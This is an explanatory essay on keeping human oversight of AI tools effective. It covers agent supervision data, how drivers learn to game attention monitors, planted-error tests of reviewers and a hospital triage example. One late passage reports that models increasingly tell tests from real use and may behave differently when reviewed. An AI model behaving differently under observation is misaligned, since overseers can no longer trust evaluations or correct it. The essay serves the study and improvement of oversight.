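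Sampling alone can't reliably detect rare, severe harms. Suppose the triage tool makes one potentially fatal error in 10,000 rankings and handles 20,000 patients a year. It would make about two such errors a year, but a sample of 300 rankings would include none of them 97% of the time. To rule out a higher error rate, the hospital would have to check every ranking in 500 shifts of 60 patients, and start again with each new version of the model. Even if a sample included a fatal error, reviewers would usually find it after the patient had been harmed. The hospital needs safeguards that act earlier, such as having a nurse confirm every "non-urgent" ranking.

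### Whether experienced users supervise more or less

Software can record every approval and interruption, so evidence about oversight is easy to collect from users' behaviour but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examines how supervision of Claude Code changes as people gain experience. A turn here is one stretch of the agent's work, ending when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

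| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

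It also gives reasons for caution. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the shift may be people changing the setting once they learn it exists. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And code is unusually easy to test before release, so the pattern may not apply to medicine or law.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

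Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as progress too. Both readings may be right, but if a rise and a fall in interventions can both indicate progress, the number of interventions is hard to interpret without a count of the actions that needed one.

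Evidence from outside the company is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, even when the agent wrote nearly all the code. These users were engaged, but most of their objections came after the agent had finished a turn. By then, a correction can fix code but may not recover a deleted database.

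Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they rarely watched agents in real time. Most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They relied instead on setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the result. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which is a sensible adjustment to the stakes. The interviews date from mid-2025 and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, so habits may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

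*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that checking an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, so people need to assess what it does while it is running. Some of the developers assumed that an agent had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that code was correct.

The most likely explanation is that experienced users move from approving actions beforehand to correcting them during or after the work. This approach suits reversible tasks, but the shift does not show that experienced users prevent more harm, and Anthropic's data on other agents give some reason for concern. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

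Anthropic uses its findings to argue against laws that would require approval of every action. The testers' poor catch rate with approval prompts supports that argument, but nobody has shown that users catch more by interrupting. To compare the two fairly, researchers would plant the same dangerous action in sessions with and without manual approval, and count how many new and experienced users stopped it before it took effect.

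### What drivers do when the car watches them

The best-studied case of monitoring a human supervisor is partly automated driving. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver is on the loop, watching the road and ready to take over. Drivers' attention wanders, so many cars monitor them and issue alerts.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. The car used slight turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected no such force, it showed a reminder on the screen, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers received 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles.

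| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time with no hands on the wheel around reminders | – | 33 percentage points higher |
| Time looking away from the road around reminders | – | 9 percentage points higher |

Escalated alerts fell by 64% because the drivers had learned how long they could look away before the alarms grew louder. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. A few used a knee to satisfy the sensor. The fall in escalated alerts alone would wrongly suggest that the drivers had become more attentive.

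The sensor also made the opposite mistake. In about half of the reminders the researchers could assess, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough to register. Such alerts give attentive drivers a reason to treat them as a nuisance.

This was a small study of an older system, and 12 of the 14 drivers were men. It measured behaviour only in the seconds around each alert and does not show whether the drivers became more likely to crash. There is also evidence of growing distraction beyond Tesla. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an article from the US road safety institute IIHS, reports that drivers using a Volvo system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

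Newer systems track the driver's face or eyes, which is closer to measuring attention. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, reports that all new cars sold in Europe must now have distraction warnings, which makes cameras and sensors inside the car essential. But Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that investigators found such systems cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one holding a phone up in front of their face.

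In the two BlueCruise crashes, cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away (CNN, 2026). The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to drivers relying too much on the automation, though one driver was also drunk. It found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction" (Collision Repair Mag). Ford replied that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures. The NTSB asked for better monitoring and for changes to reduce speeding, since drivers could set the system to 20 mph above the limit. Lower speeds would reduce the harm even when monitoring failed.

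An office reviewer can learn to satisfy a monitor in the same way. If the hospital makes nurses tick a box saying "I have read the notes", they may tick it without reading. They may also wait through a compulsory 30-second delay without reviewing the case, and a target for overrides would give them a reason to overrule correct rankings. The comparison isn't exact, because driving is a continuous task and triage is a series of separate judgments, but in both cases the useful test is whether the person reacts to a real hazard.

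### Planting errors in live work

Planted errors provide that test. The software would occasionally show a nurse an incorrect ranking and save the original. Once the nurse had confirmed or overruled the incorrect ranking, the software would reveal the error and restore the original before the queue changed. The hospital should rehearse the restoration thoroughly, because if it failed, the planted error could affect the real queue and endanger patients. Anthropic's approval study avoided this problem by showing a dangerous command that could never run.

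The more errors the hospital plants, the smaller the decline it can detect. If nurses catch 12 of 20 one month and 8 of 20 the next, the drop could easily be due to chance, but a drop from 60 of 100 to 40 of 100 almost certainly isn't. At one planted error a shift, one nurse would need 100 shifts to reach 100, so the hospital should pool results from several nurses.

Planting errors also changes what it measures. If 1% of rankings are wrong, a nurse sees an average of only 0.6 real errors in a shift of 60 patients. Planting one error per shift nearly triples the total, which may keep the nurse alert. The added alertness is a benefit, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. It also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the hospital should keep adding newly discovered faults to the set it plants.

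The people who check the random samples need the same test. Without it, the hospital doesn't know d and cannot tell whether 300 clean outputs mean an error rate below 1% or below 7%.

### Moving a use up or down

The operator's own tiers depend on the stakes, so a low error rate alone cannot take a use below its minimum tier. A wrong ranking can kill a patient, even if such errors are rare. There are two good reasons to move a use down. The operator may have limited what the tool can do, so that an error does less harm, or it may have chosen a higher tier because of an open question that it has since answered. A good record can justify removing safeguards the operator added beyond the tier's fixed set.

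| | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One serious incident or near miss, a catch rate below the agreed minimum, or drift nobody can explain | A change that limits the harm, or facts that replace a cautious guess, plus a clean sample of a size fixed in advance |
| Who decides | Any reviewer can suspend the use; its manager raises the tier | Someone who does not benefit from the saving, with the agreement of an expert in the work |
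| Timing | Immediately | In steps, after a trial |
| If the evidence is incomplete | Move up until someone has investigated | Stay in the current tier |

The rules are stricter for moving a use down a tier because a mistake in that direction usually does more harm. People may die if a triage tool is placed too low, whereas a parking assistant placed too high only wastes some staff time. But if uses only ever moved up, reviewers would eventually be overloaded, so each emergency move should have a date by which the operator confirms or reverses it. None of these decisions changes the legal duties attached to a use.

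A new model should trigger a review even if it is just as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Greater capability alone does not justify removing approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, whatever its capability.

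A low incident rate under human review is weak evidence that review can be removed, because the incident record includes only the errors that reviewers missed. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers stop 95 of them. The record shows five errors, or 0.05% of outputs. Without review, all 100 would get through, 20 times as many.

The operator can estimate how many errors the tool made by dividing the number of those errors that reviewers caught by the share of planted errors they caught. If nurses correctly overruled 60 rankings and caught 60% of planted errors, the tool probably made about 100 errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

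Even a correct estimate may not hold once the review ends. Users may give the system harder work as they come to trust it, and staff who no longer check cases may lose the skill to notice problems. The model itself could behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. It is a separate question whether models also behave better when a person reviews their work, but operators should allow for that possibility.

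The hospital can test whether replies about parking need review before they are sent. It could send a random tenth straight to patients and have staff check each of these within the hour and correct any mistakes. If staff find no mistakes in 300 consecutive replies, and reliably catch errors planted to test them, the hospital could send half the replies without prior review, and later all of them, while continuing to check a sample. It should restore full review if the error rate passes a limit set beforehand.

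The hospital cannot run the same trial on "non-urgent" rankings, because a correction an hour later may be too late. Instead, it could have nurses rank patients without seeing the tool's answer, then compare their rankings with the tool's and investigate every disagreement. This would reveal the tool's errors without exposing patients to them, but ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 cases without an error. Until the hospital has that evidence, a nurse should continue to confirm each "non-urgent" ranking.
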